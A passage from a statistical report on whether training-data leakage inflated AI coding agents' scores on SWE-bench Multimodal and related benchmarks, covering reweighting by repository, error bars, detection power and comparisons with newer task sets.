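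The published counts show that something of this kind happened. Repeating the hand calculation for each year gives the resolve rate that SWE-agent M would have had if its success in each repository had never changed:

| Year | Tasks | From openlayers | Actual resolve rate | Expected from the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 or earlier | 53 | 3 | 1.9% | 6.0% |
| 2019 | 96 | 4 | 7.3% | 9.9% |
| 2020 | 91 | 12 | 4.4% | 10.2% |
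| 2021 | 103 | 16 | 11.7% | 10.3% |
| 2022 | 101 | 22 | 19.8% | 17.0% |
| 2023 | 60 | 14 | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| 2024 | 13 | 8 | 53.8% | 32.8% |

SWE-agent M did worse than expected from the mix of repositories up to 2020, and better from 2021 on. Its resolve rate rose by 15.4 points between 2020 and 2022, but changes in the mix account for only 6.8 of those points. GPT-4o's training cutoff came well after 2022, so it cannot explain why the rise began. The jump in 2024 is larger than the earlier ones, though the excess of 21 points over the expected rate amounts to fewer than three tasks.

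SWE-agent M's solve rate also changed within openlayers. It solved only four tasks from 2020 across all repositories, so it solved at most four of that year's 12 openlayers tasks, or 33%. The yearly totals imply that it solved at least 32 of the 60 openlayers tasks from 2021 onwards, or 53%. Yang and colleagues' correction combines all the pre-cutoff years into one rate, so it compares the newest openlayers tasks with a group that includes the harder ones from 2020.

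The 2024 figures are less conclusive. If all seven solved tasks came from openlayers, SWE-agent M's resolve rate on that repository rose from 48% in earlier years to 88%. If only four did, the rate barely changed, from 52% to 50%. But SWE-agent M would then have solved both 2024 carbon tasks after failing all 132 earlier ones, so a large rise within openlayers is much more likely.

Nobody has established what made the later tasks easier. The issues may have described the faults more clearly, or newer versions of the code may have run more reliably in the test environment. In the notation of the first section, reweighting removes only the part of D, the gap without leakage, that comes from the mix of repositories. If newer tasks within a repository are easier, the rest of D is negative, so the total could be zero or negative even if L, the effect of leakage, is well above zero.

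An evaluator could reduce this problem by comparing the post-cutoff tasks only with those from the two or three years before the cutoff. The evaluator could also treat each combination of repository and year as a stratum. But all tasks from after 2023 are post-cutoff, so their strata would contain no pre-cutoff tasks to compare them with. The evaluator would have to assume that the earlier trend continued past the cutoff.

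Other features of the tasks can change along with the mix of repositories, even when dates are not involved. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) matched benchmark issues with comparison issues and, to remove hints, excluded pairs in which either text revealed a file path. This also changed the mix of tasks. Sphinx, a documentation tool, made up 21.8% of the 101 remaining pairs but 8.2% of the 98 excluded ones, while scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, made up 5.9% of the remaining pairs and 19.4% of the excluded ones. The remaining benchmark issues were also much shorter, averaging 172 words compared with 328 for the excluded ones. Reweighting by repository would correct the imbalance in Sphinx and scikit-learn, but not necessarily the difference in length.

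### Other evidence about leakage in these results

The systems' low scores limit how much leakage can have raised them, because a system cannot have gained more tasks from recalled solutions than it solved. SWE-agent M resolved 11.0% of the pre-cutoff tasks, so leakage added at most 11 points to that average. For Agentless JS, the limit is three points. These limits hold even if the difficulty of the tasks changed.

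The three systems share a model but also show different trends over time. Agentless JS resolved 5.5% of the tasks from 2020 (five tasks), 2.9% from 2021 (three), 1.0% from 2022 (one) and none from 2023. This decline more likely reflects how Agentless JS works, or chance given the small counts, than GPT-4o's memorization of older fixes. Memorization should also help SWE-agent M, which used the same GPT-4o but improved over the same years.

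Yang and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but judged that too few tasks came after its April 2024 training cutoff for a similar analysis. Its yearly scores are still a useful comparison for GPT-4o, which has an October 2023 cutoff. If leaked fixes had raised GPT-4o's score in 2023, it would have lost that help in 2024, while Claude could have kept some of it. GPT-4o's score should then have risen by less than Claude's. With SWE-agent M, the two scores rose by almost the same amount, Claude's from 13.3% to 46.2% and GPT-4o's from 20.0% to 53.8%. One solved task changes a 2024 score by 7.7 points, so the match rules out only a large difference, but it does suggest that the newest tasks were easier for both models.

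Nobody can repeat the split on the latest models with the same tasks, because the newest tasks date from 2024, long before the training cutoff of models such as Claude Opus 5. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multimodal* page lists a score of 59.4% for that model, which Anthropic ran in its own test setup. Leakage could account for far more percentage points of that score than of GPT-4o's 12.2%, but there are no post-cutoff tasks to check it against. The SWE-bench website also now lists 480 multimodal tasks instead of 517, so anyone repeating the analysis would first have to recount them by repository and year.

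### Imaging-101: older tasks, higher scores and no adjustment

Evaluators can also sort tasks by age without splitting them at a cutoff. *Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) groups 57 scientific imaging tasks by the decade in which their source papers were published, from the 1970s to the 2020s. In each task, a program must reconstruct a picture from indirect measurements, as in a CT scan. AI agents succeeded more often on the tasks from older papers.

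Contamination would push scores in this direction. Methods from the 1970s have spread through textbooks and public code for decades, so a model's training data probably includes many versions of them. But the newer tasks are also more complex and need longer programs, which would lower scores on them even if none of the solutions were in the training data. Chen and colleagues report both patterns but do not adjust one for the other, so their provisional results cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty.

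An adjustment would need to compare old and new tasks of similar complexity, for instance by grouping them by program length, but there are too few tasks to do this well. Dividing 57 tasks into six decades and just two lengths gives an average of fewer than five tasks per group, and some groups may well be empty. A regression like the one Roberts and colleagues used would avoid empty groups, but its estimates would be very uncertain because even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed only 17 tasks.

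Program length would not capture every difference either. Chen and colleagues found that when agents had to write individual functions, they ran out of attempts far more often on tasks using specialized packages than on those using standard ones. If newer methods depend more on specialized packages, two programs of the same length could differ greatly in difficulty.

The comparison also lacks a group of tasks that the models could not have seen. Each task builds on an open-source implementation of the method, which may have been in the training data even when the paper is recent. Grouping methods by decade separates them by how much related text a model has probably read, whereas GPT-4o's October 2023 cutoff separates fixes it might have seen from fixes it almost certainly had not. Even a perfect adjustment for complexity would show only whether success rises with a method's age, which could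 happen because a model understands older methods better, without recalling any particular solution.

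## What 17 post-cutoff tasks can and cannot show

After reweighting, all three systems still scored higher on the newer SWE-bench Multimodal tasks than on the older ones, and Yang and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of solution leakage. That conclusion depends on 17 post-cutoff tasks, so each one solved adds 5.9 percentage points to a system's post-cutoff score. Readers therefore need to know how far chance could have moved the scores and how much leakage would be needed for the comparison to usually detect it.

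Yang and colleagues gave no error bars for this comparison. The counts, intervals and probabilities below are this report's calculations from their published percentages.

### Recovering the counts

Of the 517 tasks in the test split, 500 are older than the cutoff. The systems solved 11.0%, 3.0% and 5.0% of these, or 55, 15 and 25 tasks. Adding the 8, 1 and 7 newer tasks they solved gives totals to check against the rates for each repository.

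| System, with GPT-4o | Older tasks solved | Newer tasks solved | Sum | Total from the repository rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent M | 55 of 500 | 8 of 17 | 63 | 63 |
| Agentless JS | 15 of 500 | 1 of 17 | 16 | 16 |
| RAG | 25 of 500 | 7 of 17 | 32 | 32 |

The totals agree, which also rules out a larger group of newer tasks. Solving 16 of 34 would give SWE-agent M the same 47.1%, but its total would be 69. The one small discrepancy in the paper is that RAG's headline rate of 6.0% implies 31 solved tasks, while the breakdowns by repository, year and cutoff all imply 32.

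The reweighted rates also show where the 17 tasks came from. Given the published counts for each year, only one mix reproduces all three rates: nine tasks from openlayers, three from carbon, two from next, and one each from bpmn-js and prettier. The last task came either from prettier or from a repository where none of the systems solved anything. The same fit gives the results within openlayers:

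| System | Older openlayers tasks | Newer openlayers tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent M | 34 of 70 (49%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Agentless JS | 3 of 70 (4%) | 0 of 9 |
| RAG | 17 of 70 (24%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |

Outside openlayers, SWE-agent M solved one newer task (from prettier) and Agentless JS solved one (from next). The comparison for SWE-agent M and RAG is therefore mostly between 70 older openlayers tasks and nine newer ones.

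### Two unequal errors

Each side of the comparison has its own chance error. For the reweighted pre-cutoff rate, the variance is:

variance = sum over repositories of share² × rate × (1 − rate) / (older tasks in the repository)

Here "share" is the repository's share of the 17 newer tasks, and "rate" is the system's resolve rate on its older ones. For SWE-agent M, openlayers contributes (9/17)² × 0.486 × 0.514 / 70, or about 0.00100, to the variance. The other repositories bring the total to 0.00102. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of that total, or 3.2 percentage points.

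The ordinary pre-cutoff average of 11.0% has a standard error of 1.4 points. Reweighting more than doubles that error because it puts over half the weight on 70 of the 500 tasks. Removing the bias caused by the mix of repositories is well worth the larger error, but the error would grow much more for a benchmark with few tasks in the heavily weighted repository.

The post-cutoff rate, with 8 of 17 tasks solved, has a far larger standard error of √(0.471 × 0.529 / 17), or 12.1 points. Errors from separate samples combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 12.5 points. Adding older tasks would barely reduce this, since it would still be 12.1 points even if the pre-cutoff rate were known exactly.

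The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, is unreliable with so few tasks. For Agentless JS it would run from −5% to 17%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true score. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the interval shrinks to a single point.

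Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among other methods. It contains every true rate reasonably compatible with the observed count, and it always stays between 0% and 100%. For SWE-agent M's 8 of 17 tasks, the interval runs from 26% to 69%, which just includes the reweighted rate of 27.6%.

### Could chance explain the rise?

If SWE-agent M had a 27.6% chance of solving each newer task, it would solve eight or more of the 17 about 7% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for all three systems.

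| System | 95% interval for the post-cutoff rate | Reweighted pre-cutoff rate | Chance of solving at least as many as it did | Chance of solving none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent M | 26% to 69% | 27.6% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Agentless JS | 1% to 27% | 3.1% | 41% | 59% |
| RAG | 22% to 64% | 13.6% | 0.5% | 8% |

These probabilities assume that every newer task is equally hard and that the pre-cutoff rate is exact. A permutation test avoids both assumptions. It keeps each repository's solved and unsolved results, reshuffles which of that repository's tasks count as newer, and measures how often the newer group would contain at least as many solved tasks as it actually did. For SWE-agent M this happens in 5% or 6% of reshuffles, depending on where the seventeenth task came from, so its rise could plausibly be luck.

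RAG's rise is harder to explain by chance. The permutation test again gives about 0.5%, which is still small after allowing for RAG being the most extreme of three systems. The most likely explanation is that the newer openlayers tasks were easier than the older ones. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have learned some of the later fixes despite its stated cutoff. Either would violate one of the comparison's assumptions.

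### How much leakage could the comparison have revealed?

Leakage should show up as a lower solve rate on the newer tasks. Suppose again that, without leakage, SWE-agent M would have a 27.6% chance of solving each newer task. It would then solve at most one of the 17 about 3% of the time, and at most two about 11% of the time. A test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% can therefore detect a drop only if SWE-agent M solves at most one task. Using a separate rate for each repository gives the same threshold.

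| True rate on the newer tasks | Fall from 27.6% | Chance that the test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 17.6% | 10 points | 17% |
| 13.8% | 13.8 points | 30% |
| 5% | 22.6 points | 79% |

In the second row, recall supplied half of the reweighted pre-cutoff score, and the test would miss this about 70% of the time. The test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting leakage only if leakage accounted for more than four-fifths of that score. Detecting a 50% drop with the same probability would take about 60 post-cutoff tasks.

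For the other two systems, no result could have been significant. At their old solve rates, Agentless JS would have a 59% chance of solving none of the 17 tasks, and RAG would have an 8% chance. Solving none would be significant only with at least 21 newer tasks for RAG and 96 for Agentless JS. Their results therefore can't be used to test for leakage, although RAG's rise is some evidence about the difficulty of the tasks.

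A common shortcut gives a similar answer for SWE-agent M. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) calculates the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a two-sided 5% test would detect 80% of the time, as 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 35 points, more than the 27.6 points SWE-agent M could lose. The formula is inaccurate this close to zero, so counting the possible outcomes is better, but the formula is a quick way to see that the sample is too small.

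Methods that make fewer assumptions need even larger gaps. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) derives a lower limit on the share of contaminated items from three samples: one to audit, one known to be clean and one known to be contaminated. The method takes the gap between the average scores of the first two samples and subtracts a margin for each. At 95% confidence, the margins are about 7 points for 500 audited tasks and 38 points for 17 clean ones, so the older tasks would have to score about 44 points higher than the clean ones before the limit rose above zero. The method is deliberately conservative, but most of the required gap comes from having only 17 clean tasks.

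### What "no indication" means here

If a test would miss most leaks, failing to find a drop in score is only weak evidence against a leak. But SWE-agent M's score rose by 19.5 points on the newer tasks, which is more informative. Combining the errors in the older and newer scores gives a 95% interval of roughly −42 to +2 points for the adjusted gap (older minus newer). If the newer tasks were exactly as hard as the older ones within each repository, leakage would be unlikely to have raised the reweighted score by more than about two points.

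This limit on leakage assumes that the newer tasks were as hard for SWE-agent M as the older ones. If they were 20 points easier for reasons unrelated to leakage, the same interval would allow up to about 22 points of leakage. RAG's results and the rise in SWE-agent M's scores before 2023 both make some change in difficulty likely, but neither shows how large it was. More tasks from the same period would narrow the interval but would not measure that change.

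Yang and colleagues' wording is therefore right if taken literally. None of the systems did worse after the cutoff, so the comparison gives no positive sign of leakage. But it does not rule out leakage, and it would support a low limit on the amount of leakage only if someone showed that the newer tasks were not easier.

*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compared models' scores on Vietnamese exams from 2025, which had been public for over a year, with their scores on new exams from 2026. It found no statistically significant difference across ten subjects after adjusting for changes in human scores, and called this a null result rather than proof that there was no contamination. It recommends using only the 2026 exams for models that could not have seen them.

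Other kinds of contamination test can also miss contamination. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) gives models the beginning of a benchmark problem and checks whether they can reproduce the rest. It advises treating a negative result as weak evidence, because models fine-tuned from heavily flagged base models showed almost no recall. If two different methods both miss most cases, negative results from both are still weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

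### Why Claude 3.5 Sonnet was left out

Only 13 test tasks date from 2024. Yang and colleagues judged that too few of them came after Claude's April cutoff for a similar analysis.

A system with a pre-cutoff solve rate of 27.6%, the rate for GPT-4o, would have to fail at least ten newer tasks in a row before the drop was statistically significant. At least ten of the 13 tasks would therefore have to date from after April for the test to detect any drop, and even then it would detect only total failure. SWE-agent M solved six of the 13 with Claude, but some of those tasks predate Claude's cutoff, so this score cannot replace a post-cutoff one.

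### Choosing the strata

Dividing each repository by year would make the older and newer tasks more alike, but it would also leave fewer tasks in each group. Twelve repositories and the seven periods in the published table make 84 cells. Of these, 24 are empty and another 29 have fewer than five tasks.

The reweighted rate is less certain when it relies on small groups of tasks. If the correction used only the 13 openlayers tasks from 2023 that predate the cutoff, instead of all 70 older ones, its standard error would rise from about 3 points to about 7. That larger error might be acceptable if difficulty changed sharply over the years. The restriction would not improve the post-cutoff side, which would still have nine openlayers tasks.

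Very small cells can also make the standard error look smaller than it is. SWE-agent M solved none of the newer tasks from carbon (three tasks), next (two) or bpmn-js (one). Applying the variance formula to each repository separately would make rate × (1 − rate) zero for all three, as if their solve rates were known exactly. The overall standard error would come out at 7 or 8 points instead of 12, mostly because the cells are too small to show any variation.

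Empty cells are also a problem when evaluators sort models instead of tasks. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* grouped models by whether their training cutoffs came before or after a benchmark's release. For most benchmarks, every model could have seen the benchmark, so there were no clean models for comparison. A stable effect appeared only with a benchmark released in the middle of the range of cutoffs, where clean and exposed models overlapped in ability.

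### Remedies and their costs

Merging strata is the simplest remedy. Keeping openlayers separate and combining the other 11 repositories would give two groups, with nine and eight newer tasks. SWE-agent M solved 21 of the 430 older tasks in the combined group, so its reweighted rate would barely change, from 27.6% to 28.0%. Merging is risky because the combined group contains very different repositories, such as bpmn-js, where SWE-agent M solved 28% of tasks, and carbon, where it solved 1.5%. It happens to work here. The rate for Agentless JS, which did best on bpmn-js, would rise from 3.1% to 3.6%.

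Partial pooling is a compromise between separate strata and one large group. It pulls each repository's rate towards the overall average, and pulls hardest where there are few tasks:

adjusted rate = (solved tasks + k × overall rate) / (tasks + k)

The number k sets how much weight the overall rate gets. With k = 10 and an overall rate of 11%, SWE-agent M's rate on 12 older prettier tasks would move from 0% to 5%, which is more believable. But its openlayers rate would drop from 49% to 44%, and the reweighted total from 27.6% to about 26%. Pooling brings back some of the bias that reweighting removed, because the openlayers rate really does differ from the overall rate. Analysts can estimate k from how much the repositories vary, and a small k is appropriate when they vary this much.

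The value that estimates are pulled toward also matters. The simple Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts by assuming that all true rates are equally likely, which amounts to adding one success and one failure. If a system fails both of two tasks, its estimated rate is then 25%. That is sensible when nothing else is known, but far too high for a repository like next, where SWE-agent M also failed all 37 older tasks.

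Exact and permutation tests avoid the misleading standard errors that tiny cells produce, but some repositories contribute little information to them. SWE-agent M solved none of the tasks from `next`, so reshuffling their dates never changes the number solved on either side of the cutoff. Almost all the evidence in its test comes from `openlayers`. These tests also can't distinguish leakage from a change in difficulty, since both alter the results on one side of the cutoff.

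Repeated runs reduce a different kind of error. An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this variation from the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average run-to-run variance / K) / n

Here n is the number of tasks and K the number of runs on each. A larger K shrinks only the second part. In Miller's example, where the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, unlimited runs remove two-thirds of the variance. With 17 tasks, that would cut the standard error from about 12 points to 7. If most tasks are ones the agent always solves or always fails, the gain will be much smaller.

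SWE-agent M with GPT-4o cost an average of $2.94 per task, so ten runs on all 17 newer tasks would cost only about $500. These runs would show whether the eight successes were repeatable, but not whether a different set of 17 tasks would have given a similar score.

Only more tasks can do that, and they come slowly. The 12 test repositories supplied about 100 usable tasks a year in 2021 and 2022. Adding repositories is faster, but Yang and colleagues spent an average of ten hours of manual work per repository getting the software to run. New repositories also need both older and newer tasks, or they add empty cells. Waiting for more tasks has another drawback. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that combining periods to narrow an interval can mix different kinds of tasks or cross a model's cutoff.

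### Is five points a sensible warning level?

Jarmak describes an evaluation framework that stores scores from before and after the cutoff with every result and issues a warning when they differ by more than five percentage points. Jarmak says there is no evidence that this threshold detects exposure. So far the warning has appeared only on replayed test data.

For the threshold to work as a statistical test, the number of tasks must be large. With a two-sided 5% test, an 80% chance of detection and a pre-cutoff rate known exactly, the number of newer tasks needed is:

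n = 2.8² × rate × (1 − rate) / 0.05²

This gives about 630 tasks at a rate of 27.6% and about 780 at 50%. At their 2021 and 2022 pace, the SWE-bench Multimodal repositories would take six to eight years to produce that many tasks, and by then few people would still be interested in the model.

In practice the older rate has an error too. If an evaluator estimates both rates from equally large samples, each sample needs twice as many tasks. For SWE-agent M, the reweighted rate has a 3.2-point error, so even with unlimited newer tasks in the same mix, the minimum detectable effect would be about nine points.

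Comparing two models takes fewer tasks than comparing scores across a cutoff, because both models can attempt the same tasks. As Miller explains, subtracting their scores task by task removes much of the variation in difficulty. A comparison across a cutoff cannot use this method, because the tasks before and after the cutoff are different.

With small samples, a fixed five-point threshold produces many false warnings. Suppose SWE-agent M's true rate stayed at 27.6% on 17 newer tasks. Its measured score would still be more than five points lower about 27% of the time, triggering a false warning. If leakage had added five points to the older score, the warning would appear only 44% of the time. Large samples prevent these false warnings, but a true gap of exactly five points would still trigger the warning only about half the time, because the measured gap is equally likely to fall above or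 below the threshold. To detect a five-point gap 80% of the time, the sample must be large enough for a measured gap of 3.5 points to be statistically significant.

The framework also sorts tasks by the date their repository was created, which Jarmak admits is coarse. All 12 test repositories in SWE-bench Multimodal already had tasks by 2022, so the framework would classify all 517 tasks as older than GPT-4o's cutoff, leaving no later tasks for comparison.

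Jarmak also recommends reporting the smallest difference a comparison could have detected, and warns against treating an imprecise comparison as evidence of equality. A warning system could report this difference automatically. For SWE-agent M, it would report that the newer score was higher, and that the comparison would usually have detected a fall only if it was about 23 points or more.

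## SWE-bench against newer issues from other repositories

Evaluators who need a larger set of newer tasks than SWE-bench Multimodal had can collect issues from many other projects. They then can't reweight by repository, because the older and newer tasks come from different repositories. Several teams have compared SWE-bench with newer tasks, some from its 12 repositories and some from elsewhere. Most conclude that models remember part of the benchmark, but the gaps they report also reflect differences between the tasks.

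### Before and after 2023 in the original benchmark

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark, compared models' results on issues whose real fixes were submitted before 2023 with their results on later ones. Each model received the issue and the files that the real fix had changed. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages. SWE-Llama is a model the team trained, in two sizes, on fixes from 37 other repositories.

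| Model | Before 2023 | From 2023 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 99 of 2,034 (4.87%) | 11 of 260 (4.23%) | 0.64 points |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 81 of 2,034 (3.98%) | 10 of 260 (3.85%) | 0.13 points |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 60 of 2,034 (2.95%) | 9 of 260 (3.46%) | −0.51 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 10 of 2,034 (0.49%) | 2 of 260 (0.77%) | −0.28 points |
| GPT-4, on a quarter of the tasks | 1.96% | 0% | 1.96 points |

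Jimenez and colleagues note that most models' scores differ little between the two periods. They call this promising because it suggests that models do not "cheat" by writing out a newer version of the repository's code. But the scores were too low for the comparison to show much. For Claude 2, the minimum detectable effect is about 3.7 points, or three-quarters of its score on the older tasks.

GPT-4 is the exception. To save money, the researchers tested it on a random sample of 574 tasks. It solved ten, none of them from 2023. Only 61 of the 574 tasks date from 2023, so if the ten successes were spread at random, none would be from that year about a third of the time. GPT-4 also solved none of the 109 sampled tasks from 2020, well before its cutoff.

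The dividing line was wrong for GPT-4, whose training cutoff was September 2021. We can split the yearly results better by leaving out 2021, which falls on both sides of the cutoff. GPT-4 solved 3 of 294 tasks from before 2021 (1.0%) and 4 of 178 from 2022 and 2023 (2.2%). The apparent sign of leakage disappears, though seven solved tasks are too few to rule out leakage.

Changes in the mix of repositories could easily produce gaps as small as the ones in the table. Claude 2 resolved 6.2% of the tasks from Django, which supplies 37% of the benchmark, and 1.9% of those from the algebra system sympy. If Django's share of the tasks rose by ten percentage points and sympy's fell by the same amount, Claude 2's expected score would rise by 0.4 points, two-thirds of its gap. GPT-4 solved tasks only in Django and requests, a library for fetching web pages, so its score on any year's tasks depends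 heavily on the share that came from those two.

Readers cannot reweight the published table because Jimenez and colleagues give resolve rates by repository and by year, but not by both together. The dataset records each task's repository and the date of its fix, so anyone with the models' results on individual tasks could do the calculation.

### SWE-Bench+: newer issues from mostly the same projects

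*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger drop. The researchers collected 548 issues from the SWE-bench projects, except Django, which tracks its issues outside GitHub. The issues date from November 2023 to August 2024, after the training cutoffs of the models tested. SWE-agent with GPT-4 correctly fixed 3.97% of the original tasks but only 0.55% of the new ones.

Both figures exclude many fixes that passed the tests. On the original benchmark, Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 passing fixes by hand. They rejected 82 because the issue or its comments already contained the solution, and 78 because weak tests had let through a wrong or incomplete fix. The other 91 account for 3.97% of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks.

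Aleithan and colleagues use "solution leakage" to mean that the issue text contains the fix. This differs from leakage through training data, because a model could copy such a fix without having seen it before. They removed these issues from the new set. In the old set, they counted them as failures but kept them in the total, which lowers the older score and makes the drop look smaller than it was.

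Chance cannot explain the drop, since the 95% Wilson interval for 3 correct fixes out of 548 runs from 0.2% to 1.6%. Django's absence from the new set probably explains only a small part of it. Removing Django from the original benchmark would lower Claude 2's score from 4.8% to about 4%, a loss of roughly a sixth, whereas SWE-agent's score fell by six-sevenths. Reweighting is possible in principle because the old and new sets share 11 repositories, but with only three correct fixes, the result would depend on which repositories they came from.

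Aleithan and colleagues also tested three other systems and report that all three did worse on the new tasks. But for these systems, they compare unreviewed leaderboard scores on the old tasks with reviewed scores on the new ones. Their breakdown of the passing fixes allows a fairer comparison, though it gives only ranges for two systems because the categories do not add up to the printed totals.

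| System | Old tasks, passed tests | New tasks, passed tests | New tasks, judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG with GPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 3.6% | 0.55% |
| RAG with GPT-4 | 1.31% | 4.2% | 0.73% |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 12.47% | 3.6–5.8% | 0.55% |
| AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o | 18.83% | 7.7–8.4% | 3.83% |

On the new tasks, the two RAG systems passed the tests more often and the two agents passed less often. Leakage alone would not produce this pattern, because SWE-agent and one of the RAG systems both use GPT-4, yet their pass rates moved in opposite directions. The new tests may be easier to pass with a wrong fix, since reviewers rejected 17 of the 20 passing fixes from RAG with GPT-3.5. The agents may also have performed worse in Aleithan and colleagues' setup than in the leaderboard runs. We therefore can't tell how much of the agents' drop comes from memorization.

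### SWE-rebench: new tasks from many repositories

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for new tasks. The researchers started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues in more than 30,000 Python repositories. They kept only merged fixes that resolved one issue, changed 1 to 15 files and included tests. A language model then read each project's files and wrote installation instructions. The researchers kept a task only if some tests failed before the real fix and passed after it.

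This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. The benchmark uses a selection of 294 tasks from 169 repositories and runs every model five times with the same simple agent. The table compares the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified with their scores on the tasks from March and April 2025.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 points |
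| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.7 points |

Every model did worse on the newer tasks, and Badertdinov and colleagues say contamination might have inflated some of the older scores. They also acknowledge that automatic collection lets in badly described or unsolvable tasks, whereas engineers screened SWE-bench Verified by hand. If, for example, 40% of the newer tasks were unsolvable and the rest were just like Verified, DeepSeek's 39.7% would fall to 23.8% on the newer tasks even without contamination.

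DeepSeek's March version scored 4.5 points higher than its December version on Verified, but no higher on the newer tasks. This hints at contamination, and the comparison does not depend on the two benchmarks being equally hard. Memorization of Verified could explain the difference, but so could training aimed at similar tasks. The evidence is weak because the scores on the newer tasks come from only about 105 issues.

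Badertdinov and colleagues also compared scores on tasks from January 2025 with scores on tasks from March and April. GPT-4.1 fell from 31.1% to 26.7%, the only noticeable decline among 13 models. Its stated cutoff is June 2024, so both sets of tasks are newer than its training data and leakage is an unlikely cause. The published standard errors of about one point cover only variation between runs. With roughly 100 tasks in each period, chance differences between the two sets of tasks could account for the whole decline.

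### What to match when the repositories differ

Reweighting by repository cannot correct the comparison with Verified because the two benchmarks have little or no common support. At most 12 of SWE-rebench's 169 repositories can also be in SWE-bench, so nearly all the weight would go to repositories with no older tasks. An evaluator could keep only the shared repositories, but SWE-rebench averages fewer than two tasks per repository, so very few tasks would remain.

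The alternative is to group tasks by features that any repository can have:

- **Length of the fix** is easy to count, but it predicts difficulty poorly. Fixes in xarray, a Python library for labelled data, average 125 lines, compared with 36 in sympy. Claude 2 still resolved 6.9% of xarray's tasks and only 1.9% of sympy's.
- **Number of files edited** matters most when a model must find every place that needs changing. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that it can mislead, since a fix may repeat one trivial change across many files.
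- **Length of the issue** is a rough guide to how much information the model gets. A long issue may contain a precise diagnosis or just a long error log.
- **Amount of code shown to the model** affected Claude 2 strongly in Jimenez and colleagues' tests, where it did much worse with longer inputs. The measure is less useful for agents, which choose what to read.

Ratings of difficulty and clarity would be better. Human reviewers rated the tasks in Verified, and Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model on those ratings to label their own tasks. On 413 test cases, the model was 79% accurate at judging whether an issue was clear, slightly worse than the 80% it would have scored by always guessing the most common label. For difficulty, its accuracy was 81%, compared with 76% for always guessing "low", so groups based on these labels would still mix easy and hard tasks.

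An evaluator could combine several features in a regression, as Roberts and colleagues did with difficulty and GitHub mentions, but the estimate would still not account for unmeasured differences, such as how well known a project is. A model is usually better at working with Django than with an obscure library, even if its training data included none of Django's bug fixes.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

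Recall tests can show what a model knows without having it solve the task. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only a repository's name and the text of an issue, without the code or a list of files, and asked which file needed fixing.

| Tasks | Accuracy across the models |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 60–76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks, 200 | 57–71% |
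| Newer issues from the SWE-bench repositories, 217 | 50–68% |
| Issues from seven other popular repositories, 245 | below 53% |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on SWE-bench Verified, 76%. Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember both particular tasks and the 12 repositories in general. Some issues mention the file's path, but leaving those out did not change the pattern.

A model can name the correct file without having seen the fix. An experienced Django developer could guess where the login code is, and a model can learn a project's layout from its ordinary code. The outside repositories include PyTorch and pandas, which may simply be harder to navigate. Liang and colleagues also tested RefactorBench, a set of code-restructuring tasks, but its instructions average 15 tokens, compared with 451 for Verified, so low accuracy there is weak evidence of contamination in Verified.

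The newer issues from the SWE-bench repositories are the best comparison because they come from the same projects. However, reviewers chose Verified's issues partly for their clarity, which makes the right file easier to guess. Most of the newer issues also postdate the SWE-bench dataset, but not necessarily the training cutoffs of the models, some of which came out in 2025. The drop of about eight points at the top of the range therefore doesn't cleanly measure the difference between scores on issues from before and after the cutoff.

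In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that needed fixing and asked models to write them again. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the output that also appeared in the real fix. The highest overlap was 34.9% on Verified. On newer issues from the same repositories it was 18.2%, about the same as on code from other repositories. General familiarity with the repositories cannot easily explain the difference between Verified and the newer issues.

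But most of a repaired function usually matches the faulty version, which was public for longer. When Liang and colleagues compared models' output with both versions, the output on Verified was closer to the fixed version by a few percentage points at most. Much of the overlap may therefore come from remembering the faulty function rather than its repair. They also report in their appendix that on newer issues, most models' output was closer to the faulty version. This difference between older and newer issues is consistent with the models having seen some of the older fixes.

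### Finding every file

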